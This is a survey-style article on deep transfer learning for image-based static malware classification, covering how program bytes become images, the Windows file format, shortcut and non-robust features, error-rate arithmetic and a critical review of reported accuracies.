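# Deep transfer learning for malware classification: accuracy, shortcut features and adversarial robustness

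## Static malware detection and the ways a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, locking a victim's files for ransom or giving a stranger control of a computer. Static malware detection means judging whether a file is malware from its contents, without running it. One way to do this is deep transfer learning. Researchers start with a deep neural network, a classifier with many layers of adjustable weights, that has already learned to sort ordinary photographs. They then adapt it to classify greyscale pictures made from the bytes of program files. Some published accuracies for this method exceed 99%.

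Accuracy is the share of files in one collection that the network classified correctly. It does not show which properties of the files the network relied on. This matters more in malware detection than in most uses of image recognition, because malware writers change their files to evade detectors, and a detector that relies on an incidental property may fail as soon as that property changes.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) distinguishes two tasks that are both called "malware classification". Detection separates malicious files from benign ones. Family classification assigns a file already known to be malicious to a group of related programs, such as Conficker, which was prevalent in 2008 and 2009 and went through five major revisions. A family classifier trained only on malware has no benign class, so its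 accuracy does not measure false alarms.

### Why judge a file without running it

Antivirus products have long relied on signatures, which are byte patterns or checksums taken from known malware. Matching a file against them takes little computation and is rarely wrong, but malware can evade a signature when its bytes change. Changing a single byte changes the checksum of a whole file. A shorter pattern may survive some edits, but polymorphic malware alters itself each time it spreads, and metamorphic malware can rewrite all of its code, in both cases without changing what the malware does. Someone must also catch and study a sample before a signature for it can exist, so malware writers are typically ahead of defenders, as *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) points out.

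The volume of new files makes malware detection harder. VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus engines on the files people upload, reported an average of more than 680,000 new samples a day, according to *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020). Some were old programs that had been repackaged. Raff and Nicholas cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications appeared on only one machine. A widely used detector therefore has to judge many files that no analyst has ever seen.

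Dynamic analysis runs the program, usually inside a virtual machine, and records what it does, such as which files it creates, which settings it edits and which servers it contacts. This is the most direct way to see whether a program is malicious, but it is slow and malware can evade it. Raff and Nicholas describe programs that time certain processor instructions and behave harmlessly if these run too slowly for real hardware. Other malware acts only when a particular application is open, or when it gets a response from a server that may have since gone offline. A single run also doesn't show everything a program can do, because a program with *b* yes-or-no branches can have up to 2<sup>*b*</sup> paths through it, which is over a billion for thirty branches. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* reports that dynamic analysis takes too many resources for most detection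 engines and is mostly used by analysts who are studying new samples or writing signatures.

Static analysis therefore needs a more flexible method than matching signatures. The usual approach has been to compute features, which are numbers that describe a file, and train a classifier on them. These features typically come from header fields, the names of system functions the program calls, readable text, counts of short byte sequences (n-grams), and entropy, which measures how random the bytes look. More ambitious methods translate the code back into processor instructions, which is hard when the malware's author has designed the file to prevent it.

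Good features take expert time to design. An analyst can need around ten hours to characterise one malicious program, and practitioners in a survey that Raff and Nicholas cite gave figures from hours to weeks. The features also become less useful as malware writers change their code to avoid them. Chen (2019), in *Understanding the efficacy, reliability and resiliency of computer vision techniques*, adds that hand-built features can have a very large number of dimensions and still miss the overall structure of the file. Much of the appeal of using an image of the whole file is that it avoids having to translate the code, run it or list features. However, nobody has checked in advance whether the properties the network learns are related to malice.

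### What a Windows program file contains

Most of the research concerns Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable (PE) format. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza et al., 2025) describes the format's layout. A PE file begins with a small DOS header and a DOS program, which Microsoft keeps for backward compatibility. The PE header and the so-called optional header follow, and hold the information Windows needs to load the program. A section table then lists where each section begins. One section, usually named *.text*, contains the compiled code; others contain data, icons, or the import table, a list of the system functions that the program calls.

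Sections must begin at fixed intervals, commonly every 512 bytes. A section with 1,300 bytes of content therefore takes up 1,536 bytes in the file, and the 236 unused bytes are called slack bytes. The format also allows any amount of extra data, called the overlay, after the last section. A digital signature, the cryptographic proof of who published a file (unrelated to the detection signatures above), is also stored after the last section.

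The file's layout lets an attacker change some parts much more freely than others. Filling the slack bytes, appending a megabyte of text to the overlay or altering most of the DOS part normally leaves the program working as before, but changing one byte inside an instruction may crash it. Functionality-preserving changes are those after which the program still runs and does the same thing, and they are the only changes useful to an attacker who wants the malware to work.

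A packer compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a new one that contains an unpacking routine. When a user starts the packed file, the routine restores the original program in memory and jumps to it. UPX, a popular packer, does this in a single step. Aghakhani and colleagues describe six types of packer, the most elaborate of which unpacks only a fragment of the original at a time, sometimes a single instruction. On disk, the packed file contains the unpacking routine, some headers, and a block of transformed bytes in place of the original code.

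Legitimate software companies also pack their products, to hinder copying and reverse engineering or to shrink the download. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a study of 3 million web downloads in which 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the benign ones used known packers. At those rates, finding a known packer multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by only about 1.07. The gap was wider in their own data from a security vendor, where 75% of malware and at most 50% of benign files were packed, and they treat both numbers as lower bounds. The static models in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) still detected malware behind off-the-shelf packers, though the paper warns that newer tools could target static models specifically.

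### Counting errors

Four measures recur in this literature. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags. Accuracy is the share of all files that it gets right, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The two rates do not depend on how common malware is, whereas precision depends on it heavily. If a fraction π of all files is malicious, the recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, then

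$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Microsoft reported that STAMINA, an image-based detector it studied with Intel, reached 99.66% recall at a false positive rate of 2.58%, and 87.05% recall when the researchers held the false positive rate to 0.1%. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, these rates would produce the following results for a million files.

| Setting | Malicious files flagged | Benign files flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
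|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.66% recall, 2.58% false positives | 997 | 25,774 | about 4% | 97.4% |
| 87.05% recall, 0.1% false positives | 871 | 999 | about 47% | 99.9% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 99.9% |

About 24 of every 25 alarms are therefore false, even though the detector finds nearly all malware. The stricter setting reduces false alarms to about the number of true ones, but it misses some 130 malicious files, compared with 3 or 4 at the looser setting. Accuracy is close to useless at this base rate, because a program that never raises an alarm is as accurate as the better detector. The assumption that 1 in 1,000 files is malicious is only illustrative, but the real share is usually far lower than in experiments, where malware often makes up half of the files.

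*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls neglecting this arithmetic the base rate fallacy. Its review of thirty papers from leading security conferences found that more than half used performance measures at least partly unsuited to the application. There is no agreed limit on false alarms. Raff and Nicholas report that most work that takes them seriously achieves a rate between 1% and 0.1%. They consider this important because users who have to overrule a detector too often stop using it.

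### Shortcuts, non-robust features and adversarial examples

A malware detector may score well on tests by relying on irrelevant features. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same arrangement but does no better than guessing when the positions change, because it learned to use location rather than shape. The same paper describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible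 in the image, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

A randomly chosen test set cannot expose a shortcut, since it comes from the same collection as the training data and contains the same shortcut. Arp and colleagues showed this with Android malware detectors. They combined 10,000 benign apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malicious ones with 1,000 from Google's store. The recall of one well-known detector, Drebin, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Drebin had been separating apps in large part by store, and the web address play.google.com was among its five strongest indicators of a benign app.

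In malware classification, a shortcut feature is a property that predicts the label in a dataset but does not make a file malicious. For example, file length can be a shortcut feature.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. In a photograph the change is usually too faint to see, but a change to a program can be obvious as long as the file still works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces many such errors to properties of the data that do predict the label, but whose relationship to the label an attacker can reverse by altering the input. The paper defines these properties formally.

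Let *x* be an input, here a file, and *y* its label, +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. The pairs (*x*, *y*) come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the source of the data, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it. A feature *f* is any function that assigns a number to each input, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. For a number ρ greater than zero, the feature is ρ-useful if

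$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho .$$

The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive whenever the feature points towards the correct label, so ρ measures how well feature and label go together. Now let an attacker interfere. Write δ for a single change, Δ(*x*) for the set of changes permitted on input *x*, and *x* + δ for the altered input. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if

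$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

Here inf (infimum) is the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. To be robust, a feature must still agree with the label on average after the attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to each input separately. A useful, non-robust feature meets the usefulness condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0, so the attacker can push the average below zero and make the feature disagree with the label on average. Ordinary training minimises average error on unaltered data, so it favours features with a high ρ, whether or not they are robust.

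To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues very slightly altered each training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, until a trained network put it in another class. They then labelled each altered picture with that other class and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. Yet the new network classified unaltered test pictures well, so the alterations must have contained information about the real classes.

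Researchers still disagree about how far this explanation applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, and proposes measuring usefulness across several ways of training a network instead of one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a category of "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights and involve no predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that such adversarial examples can exist, and Geirhos and colleagues say only that adversarial examples result "at least partly" from shortcut learning. So a successful attack on a malware detector does not by itself prove that the detector was using a shortcut.

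"Shortcut" and "non-robust" also describe different faults. A shortcut is a property that is not relevant to malice, while a non-robust property is one that an attacker can change. Two invented cases show the difference. In both, half the files are malicious and half are benign, and the attacker alters only the malicious ones.

Some malware does its harm by writing into the memory of other running programs. Let a feature be +1 if a file's import table names the system function for this and −1 if it does not, and suppose that 90% of malicious files and 10% of benign ones name it (debuggers, for example, have legitimate uses for it). If malicious files are labelled +1 and benign files −1, in equal numbers, the average product of feature and label is 0.8, so the feature is 0.8-useful. The signal is genuine because it concerns what the program does. But an attacker can make the program look up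 the function at run time, which removes the name from the table without changing the program's behaviour. If every malicious file does this, the malicious files contribute −1 and the benign files still contribute 0.8, so the average falls to −0.1 and the feature is non-robust.

Now let the feature be +1 if a file has no valid digital signature and −1 if it has one, and suppose again that 90% of the malware and 10% of the benign files lack one, so ρ is still 0.8. An attacker can't add a valid signature to malware without a private key that only a certified publisher should hold. The worst case is therefore the same as the ordinary one, and the feature is robustly useful with γ = 0.8. Yet it is a shortcut if the aim is to recognise malicious code, because a classifier that relies on it will flag a hobbyist's harmless unsigned program and miss malware signed with a stolen key.

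*Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) examined a static classifier on data in which every file, benign or malicious, was packed, and found that certificate-related byte sequences, which occurred mainly in the benign files, were still among its most influential features. Matching those bytes is much weaker than verifying a signature, because anyone can copy them into a file. Whether publisher information should count as a shortcut depends on the detector's purpose, which Arp and colleagues recommend settling before the evaluation starts. A product that screens downloads has good reason to check who signed a file, but that check is not evidence that a network recognises malicious code.

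## From program file to image to classifier, step by step

Chen (2018), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Static Malware Classification*, described the full method, from a file's bytes to its predicted label, and used it for both malware detection and family classification. The network is first trained on photographs, and then only its last layer is trained on malware.

### Turning a file into a picture

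A byte can take 256 values, so software can read any file as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255. Chen divides each number by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. With 0 as black and 1 as white, each byte gives the brightness of one pixel in an image called a byteplot.

The next step arranges the list of bytes into a rectangular image. A table gives the width for each range of file sizes, and the bytes fill the rows from left to right, top to bottom. The number of rows is the file's length in bytes divided by the width, rounded up, and zeros fill the rest of the last row.

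| File size (kB) | Width (pixels) |
|---|---|
| up to 10 | 32, or leave the file out |
| over 10, up to 30 | 64 |
| over 30, up to 60 | 128 |
| over 60, up to 100 | 256 |
| over 100, up to 200 | 384 |
| over 200, up to 500 | 512 |
| over 500, up to 1,000 | 768 |
| over 1,000, up to 2,000 | 1,024 |
| over 2,000 | 2,048 |

Chen's paper prints the last row as "> 200". This is evidently a typo for 2,000, because 200 would contradict the three rows above it.

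Most of these widths predate the paper. Nataraj's slides *Malware Images*, on the 2011 work that began this line of research, give the same widths for files up to 1,000 kB and a width of 1,024 for all larger files. Nataraj chose them by "visual experiments", and the Windows program format does not require them. Because the width depends on file size, the image also carries some information about the file's length.

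The method then resizes the rectangle to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many networks trained on photographs. (Chen mentions 229 as another common size, probably a mistake for 299, the input size of later Inception networks.) These networks also expect three colour channels, for red, green and blue. A byteplot has only a grey channel, so the method uses it for all three, which adds no information.

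How much detail a file loses in resizing depends on its size. A file of 150,000 bytes becomes an image 384 pixels wide and 391 high, with 144 zeros padding the last row. Resizing reduces these 150,144 pixels to 50,176, so each final pixel represents about three bytes. In a file of 5 million bytes, each final pixel represents about a hundred bytes. Small files are stretched instead. A file of 8,000 bytes becomes an image 32 pixels wide and 250 high, and resizing makes it seven times as wide and slightly shorter. Chen found that this distorted the patterns in very small files, and removed benign files under 5 kB from the detection experiment.

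### Texture descriptors came before neural networks

*Signal-Based Malware Classification Using 1D CNNs* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2025) traces byteplots to a 2008 proposal for a tool that let analysts scroll through a file as an image of fixed width. Network traffic with packets of varying length appeared as an irregular texture, and analysts could spot messages hidden in MP3 files.

In 2011, Lakshmanan Nataraj and three colleagues used the byteplot as input to a classifier. They did so because, according to the abstract of *Malware Images*, the pictures within many malware families look very similar in layout and texture. Malware writers often make a new variant by changing small parts of an old program, so most of the picture stays the same. The researchers tested the idea on 9,458 samples from 25 families.

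Its classifier was *k*-nearest neighbours, not a neural network. *A Comparative Assessment of Malware Classification using Binary Texture Analysis* (Nataraj, Yegneswaran and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure. The program resizes the byteplot to 64 by 64 pixels and computes a texture descriptor called GIST, which applies 20 filters that each respond to brightness changes of a particular scale and direction. Averaging the strength of each filter's response within each region of a 4 by 4 grid gives 16 numbers per filter, or 320 in all. To classify a new file, the program finds the *k* known samples (three, in the paper's experiments) whose 320 numbers are nearest in straight-line distance and assigns the most common family among them.

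This took about 50 milliseconds per file, compared with roughly three minutes to run a sample and record its behaviour. Malware classification had borrowed from photography from the start, because GIST came from work on photographs, where researchers used it to tell coasts, forests, mountains and streets apart. Chen replaced the hand-designed filters with filters that a network had learned from photographs, and used a trained layer instead of comparing each file with its neighbours.

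Two details in Nataraj's slides matter for interpreting later results. Nataraj acknowledges that the picture reveals little about what a program does, beyond the label that antivirus software has given it. Nataraj also argued that the pictures of one group of samples, which Microsoft's antivirus software had put under the single name Lolyda.AA, clearly fell into three groups. The 25 families that Chen later used include Lolyda.AA 1, 2 and 3, so some of the labels in this dataset appear to follow the look of the pictures, which makes them easier for an image classifier to predict.

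### What a convolutional layer computes

The network in Chen's experiments was Inception-V1, a convolutional neural network that Google researchers had designed for photographs. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels or filters, across a picture. For a 3 by 3 kernel *k*, a constant *b* and a picture *x* with one channel, the output at row *i* and column *j* is

$$z_{i,j}=b+\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}k_{u,v}\,x_{i+u,\,j+v}.$$

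Each kernel applies the same nine weights everywhere in the picture. If its left column holds −1, its middle column 0 and its right column +1, the output is large wherever the picture gets brighter from left to right, so the kernel detects vertical edges. The layer usually replaces negative results with zero and passes the rest on. A layer contains many kernels, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A final pooling layer averages each map of responses into one number.

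Networks trained on photographs usually develop detectors for edges and simple textures in their early layers, which could also be useful on byteplots. Padding appears black. Plain text is a fairly even mid-grey because letters occupy a narrow range of byte values. Compressed data looks like static, and the border between two sections is often a horizontal edge. Since a kernel uses the same weights everywhere, it can also respond to a texture that has moved to another part of the file.

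The comparison with photographs is weaker than it looks, though. Before resizing, and counting rows and columns from zero, the pixel at row *i* and column *j* of a byteplot of width *w* holds byte number

$$p = i\,w + j .$$

In an image *w* pixels wide, the pixel to the right of a given pixel holds the next byte, and the pixel below it holds the byte *w* positions later. A 3 by 3 kernel therefore reads three runs of three bytes, spaced *w* positions apart in the file. Vertically adjacent pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object, but in the image of a 150,000-byte program they hold bytes 384 positions apart, which may be unrelated. A small change in file size can also rearrange the image. If a program grows from 99 kB to 101 kB, the image width jumps from 256 to 384, and almost every byte gets new neighbours above and below.

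Some vertical patterns reflect real structure in the file. All the widths in the table are multiples of 32, so records of 8, 16 or 32 bytes in a data table line up in columns and produce vertical stripes. But Wilkie and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on byteplots relied more on patterns along rows than down columns, as expected if most vertical neighbours are accidental.

Treating bytes as brightness values also hides differences in meaning, because bytes are codes and two close values can stand for very different things. On Intel-compatible processors, an instruction starting with byte 116 can mean "jump if equal", and one starting with 117 can mean "jump if not equal". These instructions are opposites, but their first bytes become pixels of almost the same shade. Resizing the image then blends neighbouring bytes. A 0 and a 255, for example, average to a mid-grey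 that matches neither, so a resized byteplot can preserve the general texture of a region but not its individual instructions.

Wilkie and colleagues measured this loss. They shrank files to images of 256 by 256 pixels, enlarged them again and compared the result with the original bytes. The mean squared error was 3,758 for Android programs and 4,937 for Windows malware, or a typical error of about 61 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then repeated the test without folding the file into rows, reducing it instead to a single line of 65,536 numbers, the same as the number of pixels in the image. The errors fell to 3,238 and 4,133. Folding the file into a rectangle therefore increased the error by 16% to 19%, and most of the error came from reducing the file to so few numbers. They also attribute loss to rounding pixel values to whole numbers, but they measured an added error of only about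 1 from this.

### Training the last layer or the whole network

Chen froze every layer of Inception-V1 before the last pooling layer, keeping the weights learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The frozen layers act as a fixed function φ that turns an image *x* into a list of 1,024 numbers, *h* = φ(*x*). Chen replaced the original last layer, which assigned photographs to object categories, with a new layer that has one output for each malware family, or two outputs for detection.

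For each class *c*, the new layer has a list of 1,024 weights *w<sub>c</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>c</sub>*. It computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot h+b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)} ,$$

where *C* is the number of classes. The usual training objective is cross-entropy. For *n* training files with correct labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, it is

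$$\min_{w,\,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i).$$

A file adds almost nothing to this sum if the network gives its correct class a probability near 1, and a lot if the probability is near 0. Because φ doesn't change, the problem is ordinary logistic regression on 1,024 features. It is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. A computer can also calculate *h* once per file and store it, so each pass through the data takes very little computation. With 25 families, the classifier has 25 × 1,025 = 25,625 numbers to learn, compared with millions in the frozen layers.

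However, the new layer can only reweight measurements that were useful for photographs. If a property of malicious code does not affect those 1,024 numbers, the layer cannot learn to use it, no matter how many malware samples it is trained on.

On the 25-family dataset, Chen used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. Training ran for 25 epochs, or passes through the training data. Chen used the validation images to choose the stopping point and tested the version of the model saved after the 14th epoch.

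Malware families also differ greatly in size, and plain cross-entropy lets the large ones dominate the loss. *Image-Based Malware Type Classification on MalNet-Image Tiny* (Abouelkhaire, Yousef and Traoré, 2026) describes a common correction, which multiplies each file's loss term by *N*/(*C n<sub>c</sub>*), where *N* is the number of training files, *C* the number of classes and *n<sub>c</sub>* the number of training files in that file's class. Microsoft's 2015 competition dataset has 10,868 files in nine families, which range from 42 files (Simda) to 2,942 (one version of Kelihos). If the training set had these proportions, the loss term would be multiplied by 28.8 for a Simda file and by 0.41 for a file from that version of Kelihos. The correction gave no clear benefit in the paper's tests, which used a dataset that already lacked the four largest classes.

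Full fine-tuning trains the earlier layers as well. If θ stands for all the weights inside φ, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\,w,\,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta),$$

and θ starts from its ImageNet values instead of random ones. The filters can now adapt to byteplots. But the problem is no longer convex, and with millions of adjustable weights the network can more easily memorise a small training set.

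Farhat and Rammouz (2021), in *Malware classification using transfer learning*, combined the two approaches. They replaced the last layer of a pretrained network with a layer of 1,024 units and a classification layer. They trained only the added layers for 15 epochs, then unfroze the whole network and trained it for 10 more epochs with a very small learning rate, so each step changed the weights only slightly. Training the added layers first protects the pretrained filters, because the added layers start with random weights and their early errors would otherwise cause large, unhelpful changes to those filters.

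Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Chen also uses "fine-tune" for retraining only the last layer, so two papers that report fine-tuning may have trained very different parts of their networks.

Chen proposed combining a transferred model *M*<sub>1</sub> with a model *M*<sub>2</sub> trained from scratch by taking a weighted average of their predictions, α*M*<sub>1</sub> + β*M*<sub>2</sub> with α + β = 1, and choosing the weights that score best on a measure such as accuracy. Chen reasoned that training from scratch lets every layer learn from malware, and that a model trained this way could handle the small images that the transferred network handles badly. In a preliminary experiment, the combination did better than either model alone.

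### Why researchers reuse photograph networks

The main reason to use transfer learning is a shortage of labelled samples. After splitting the 25-family dataset, Chen had 7,481 training images, each with 50,176 pixels. A large network that starts from random weights may not reach a useful solution with so little data. Chen therefore used a small version of Inception and 28-by-28-pixel images when training from scratch for comparison. Labelling malware is also slow, whereas ImageNet is already labelled.

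Pretraining also shortens training. Farhat and Rammouz compared a pretrained VGG16, an older convolutional network, with a similar network that started from random weights. The randomly initialized network needed more than 75 epochs to reach an accuracy comparable to the pretrained network's after 25.

Reusing a pretrained network also means reusing its design. Chen says this saves considerable work, because the number of layers, their sizes and the training algorithm's settings don't have to be searched for. Farhat and Rammouz tried four pretrained networks, from the compact MobileNet to the 152-layer ResNet152, and got similar results from all of them without tuning any settings.

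Classifying an image of the file avoids disassembly and hand-built features, whether or not the network was pretrained on photographs. Papers often also credit transfer learning with this benefit, but a network trained from scratch on byteplots has it too, as did the texture descriptors of 2011.

The argument from scarce data was also stronger in 2018 than it is now. MalNet-Image, a public collection of byteplots from Android programs, has 1,262,024 images in 696 families, about as many images as the standard ImageNet training set. Labels are still a problem, since they combine the verdicts of antivirus products. Abouelkhaire and colleagues note that a smaller version of the collection treats "adsware" and "adware" as different types of malware.

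### Other ways to turn bytes into inputs

Copying the grey channel three times wastes two thirds of the network's input. An alternative is to store three consecutive bytes as the red, green and blue values of one pixel. This fits three times as many bytes into the same area, so resizing discards less. *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Cardeira, 2026), compared this encoding with greyscale and two others, and found that it scored about the same as greyscale in most tests. Colour can also mark which part of the file a byte comes from. Abouelkhaire and colleagues tested Android byteplots with different colours for the header, identifiers, class definitions and data, and found no consistent advantage over grey.

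A Markov image discards the layout and records which bytes tend to follow which. If *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of times that byte value *j* comes directly after byte value *i*, the picture is based on the proportions

$$P_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_{k=0}^{255} n_{ik}} .$$

The image always has 256 rows and 256 columns, so it needs no width table. Most of the proportions are tiny and would appear black, so Cardeira sets the brightness to 255 · *P*<sup>0.5</sup>, which raises the brightness for a proportion of 0.01 from about 3 to about 26. Moving a large section to another place in the file changes almost nothing in the image, because nearly all the byte pairs stay together. Short files leave many cells empty. A file of 10,000 bytes contains 9,999 pairs, so at least 84% of the 65,536 cells stay empty.

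*Malware Detection Using Frequency Domain-Based Image Visualization and Deep Learning* (2021) also starts from counts of byte pairs, but it turns them into images with a discrete cosine transform, which describes a pattern as a sum of waves. It uses these images to compare a shallow network with deeper ones, including ResNet, trained by transfer learning.

Entropy images show how varied the bytes are in each part of the file. Cardeira moves a window of 256 bytes along the file in steps of 16 bytes. At each stop, if *p<sub>v</sub>* is the share of bytes in the window with value *v*, the entropy is

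$$H=-\sum_{v=0}^{255}p_v\log_2 p_v .$$

*H* is 0 if all the bytes are identical and 8 if every value occurs exactly once. Rescaling this range to 0–255 gives each pixel's brightness, and the pixels are arranged as in a byteplot. Random bytes average about 7.2 in so short a window because some values repeat by chance, so encrypted or compressed regions appear nearly white. Entropy depends on how often values occur, not on which values they are. XOR, a simple form of encryption that combines every byte with the same secret number, could therefore change every pixel of the byteplot but leave the entropy image identical.

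Other researchers treat the file as a one-dimensional signal, much like a sound recording. Nataraj and Manjunath (2016), in *SPAM*, used this representation as well as images. Wilkie and colleagues resized each file to a line of 65,536 numbers and converted standard image networks to read it. A 3 by 3 kernel becomes a row of nine weights, and a kernel that moved two pixels at a time in each direction now moves four places along the line. The converted network has the same number of weights and needs the same computation, but its kernels cover nine neighbouring values instead of three groups of three. All six networks they tested did somewhat better than their two-dimensional originals, on both Android and Windows files. However, the conversion removes most of the reason for pretraining on photographs, because a kernel that learned to detect an edge in two dimensions has no obvious meaning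 when flattened.

### Pretrained networks in 2025 and 2026, and transfer between malware datasets

Research on malware images is still active. *Malware Classification from Binary Images Using Machine Learning* (Lima and Gondim, 2026) reviewed 69 studies published between 2019 and 2026. The pretrained network, or backbone, can be small and old. Abouelkhaire and colleagues used ResNet18, an 18-layer design from 2015, with ImageNet weights on 87,430 Android byteplots of 43 types. They chose it because versions with two to four times as many weights had done barely better on the full MalNet collection.

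Resizing also makes similar stretches of code look larger in short files than in long ones, because every file must fit into the same square. To address this, the researchers added a feature pyramid network, which combines the outputs of early and late layers so that the classifier can use patterns of several sizes. In their strongest configuration, it slightly improved some secondary measures but left the main score unchanged.

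They also altered the training images with methods developed for photographs. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion, and TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen image operation at a random strength. A blend of two byteplots does not correspond to any working program, so any benefit from these methods does not come from producing realistic examples of new malware.

Vision transformers, an alternative to convolutional networks, cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Wilkie and colleagues compared their signal-based network with SHERLOCK, a vision transformer that had held the best published results on MalNet. SHERLOCK's developers pretrained it by masked autoencoding, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. This method needs no labels, so it can use malware images where labelled samples are scarce. Some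 recent work doesn't use pretraining. For example, Cardeira trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for every encoding.

A network trained on one malware dataset can also be transferred to another. Two malware datasets are much more alike than photographs and byteplots, but they can still differ in age, malware families and how they were collected, a problem known as domain shift. Ajayi (2026) studied such transfers in a University of Sunderland doctoral thesis, *Detecting Binary Perturbation Using Advanced Machine Learning Techniques*, with both image-like inputs and tables of hand-built features. Transfer could reduce the number of samples and the training time a model needed, but domain shift was the main obstacle. Ajayi concludes that fine-tuning alone is usually not enough for a model to work reliably on both datasets, and that the model needs methods that explicitly align them.

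## What accuracy has been reported, and how much of it comes from pretraining

Reported accuracies for pretrained networks on malware images range from about 74% to more than 99%. To measure how much pretraining contributes, researchers have to train the same network on the same images in the same way, once starting from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. Few studies include this comparison, and Chen's 2018 paper, which reports some of the highest accuracies, does not.

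### Chen's three experiments

Chen tested the method on three datasets. The first, now usually called Malimg, dates from 2011 and has 9,458 samples from 25 families. The second was Microsoft's 2015 competition dataset, whose files lack headers, so no classifier could use header fields. The third, for malware detection, had 16,518 benign and 10,639 malicious files.

On each dataset, Chen compared the pretrained Inception-V1 with 17 other classifiers. XGBoost, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, was usually the strongest conventional classifier. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, too many for most conventional classifiers when there are only a few thousand training files. Chen therefore first used principal component analysis to replace these values with 80 or 100 weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between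 pictures as possible. Chen also ran the classifiers on pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, mostly without this step.

| Classifier | Picture size | Malimg, 25 families | Microsoft, 9 families | Benign or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Inception-V1 | 224 × 224 | 99.25% | 98.13% | 99.67% |
| XGBoost | 224 × 224, reduced | 98.44% | 96.01% | 98.16% |
| Random forest | 224 × 224, reduced | 98.12% | 95.73% | 98.05% |
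| Small Inception, from scratch | 28 × 28 | 95.28% | 94.57% | 98.42% |
| XGBoost | 28 × 28 | 95.37% | 90.15% | 94.92% |
| Random forest | 28 × 28 | 95.53% | 86.35% | 92.78% |

The pretrained network had the best accuracy in every comparison. On Malimg, it beat XGBoost by only 0.81 percentage points, or roughly 7 errors against 15 in about 940 test files. That result comes from a single random split, and another split could easily have produced a different gap. The lead on the Microsoft dataset is more convincing, at about 20 errors against 43 in about 1,087 files. The pretrained network was also much better on the small families there. With every family counted equally, its average true positive rate was 96.63%, compared with 85.80% for XGBoost.

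Chen also reports an average false positive rate of 0.030% on Malimg. Each misclassified file is a false positive for one family, and Chen averages the rates of all 25 families, so the result is close to the overall error rate of 0.75% divided by 25. A classifier with the same accuracy on fewer families would have a higher average. Because Malimg has no benign files, the figure does not measure how often benign files are mistaken for malware.

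The same arithmetic shows a mistake in the Microsoft results. Two support vector machines, another conventional type of classifier, have exactly the same scores on 28-by-28 pictures from the Microsoft dataset as on those from Malimg. One of them has an accuracy of 92.14% and an average false positive rate of 0.379%. An error rate of 7.86% should give an average false positive rate of about 0.87% with Microsoft's nine families and about 0.31% with Malimg's 25, so the scores almost certainly belong to Malimg. The mistake does not affect the pretrained network's score, but it leaves two of the 17 comparisons on the Microsoft dataset without a valid result.

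Some of the competing classifiers were also very weak. In the detection experiment, naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, classified 48.82% of the files correctly after principal component analysis. Assigning every file to the larger class would have given an accuracy of about 61%. Beating all 17 classifiers is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and the useful comparisons are with the few that worked well.

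### Picture size may explain much of the gap

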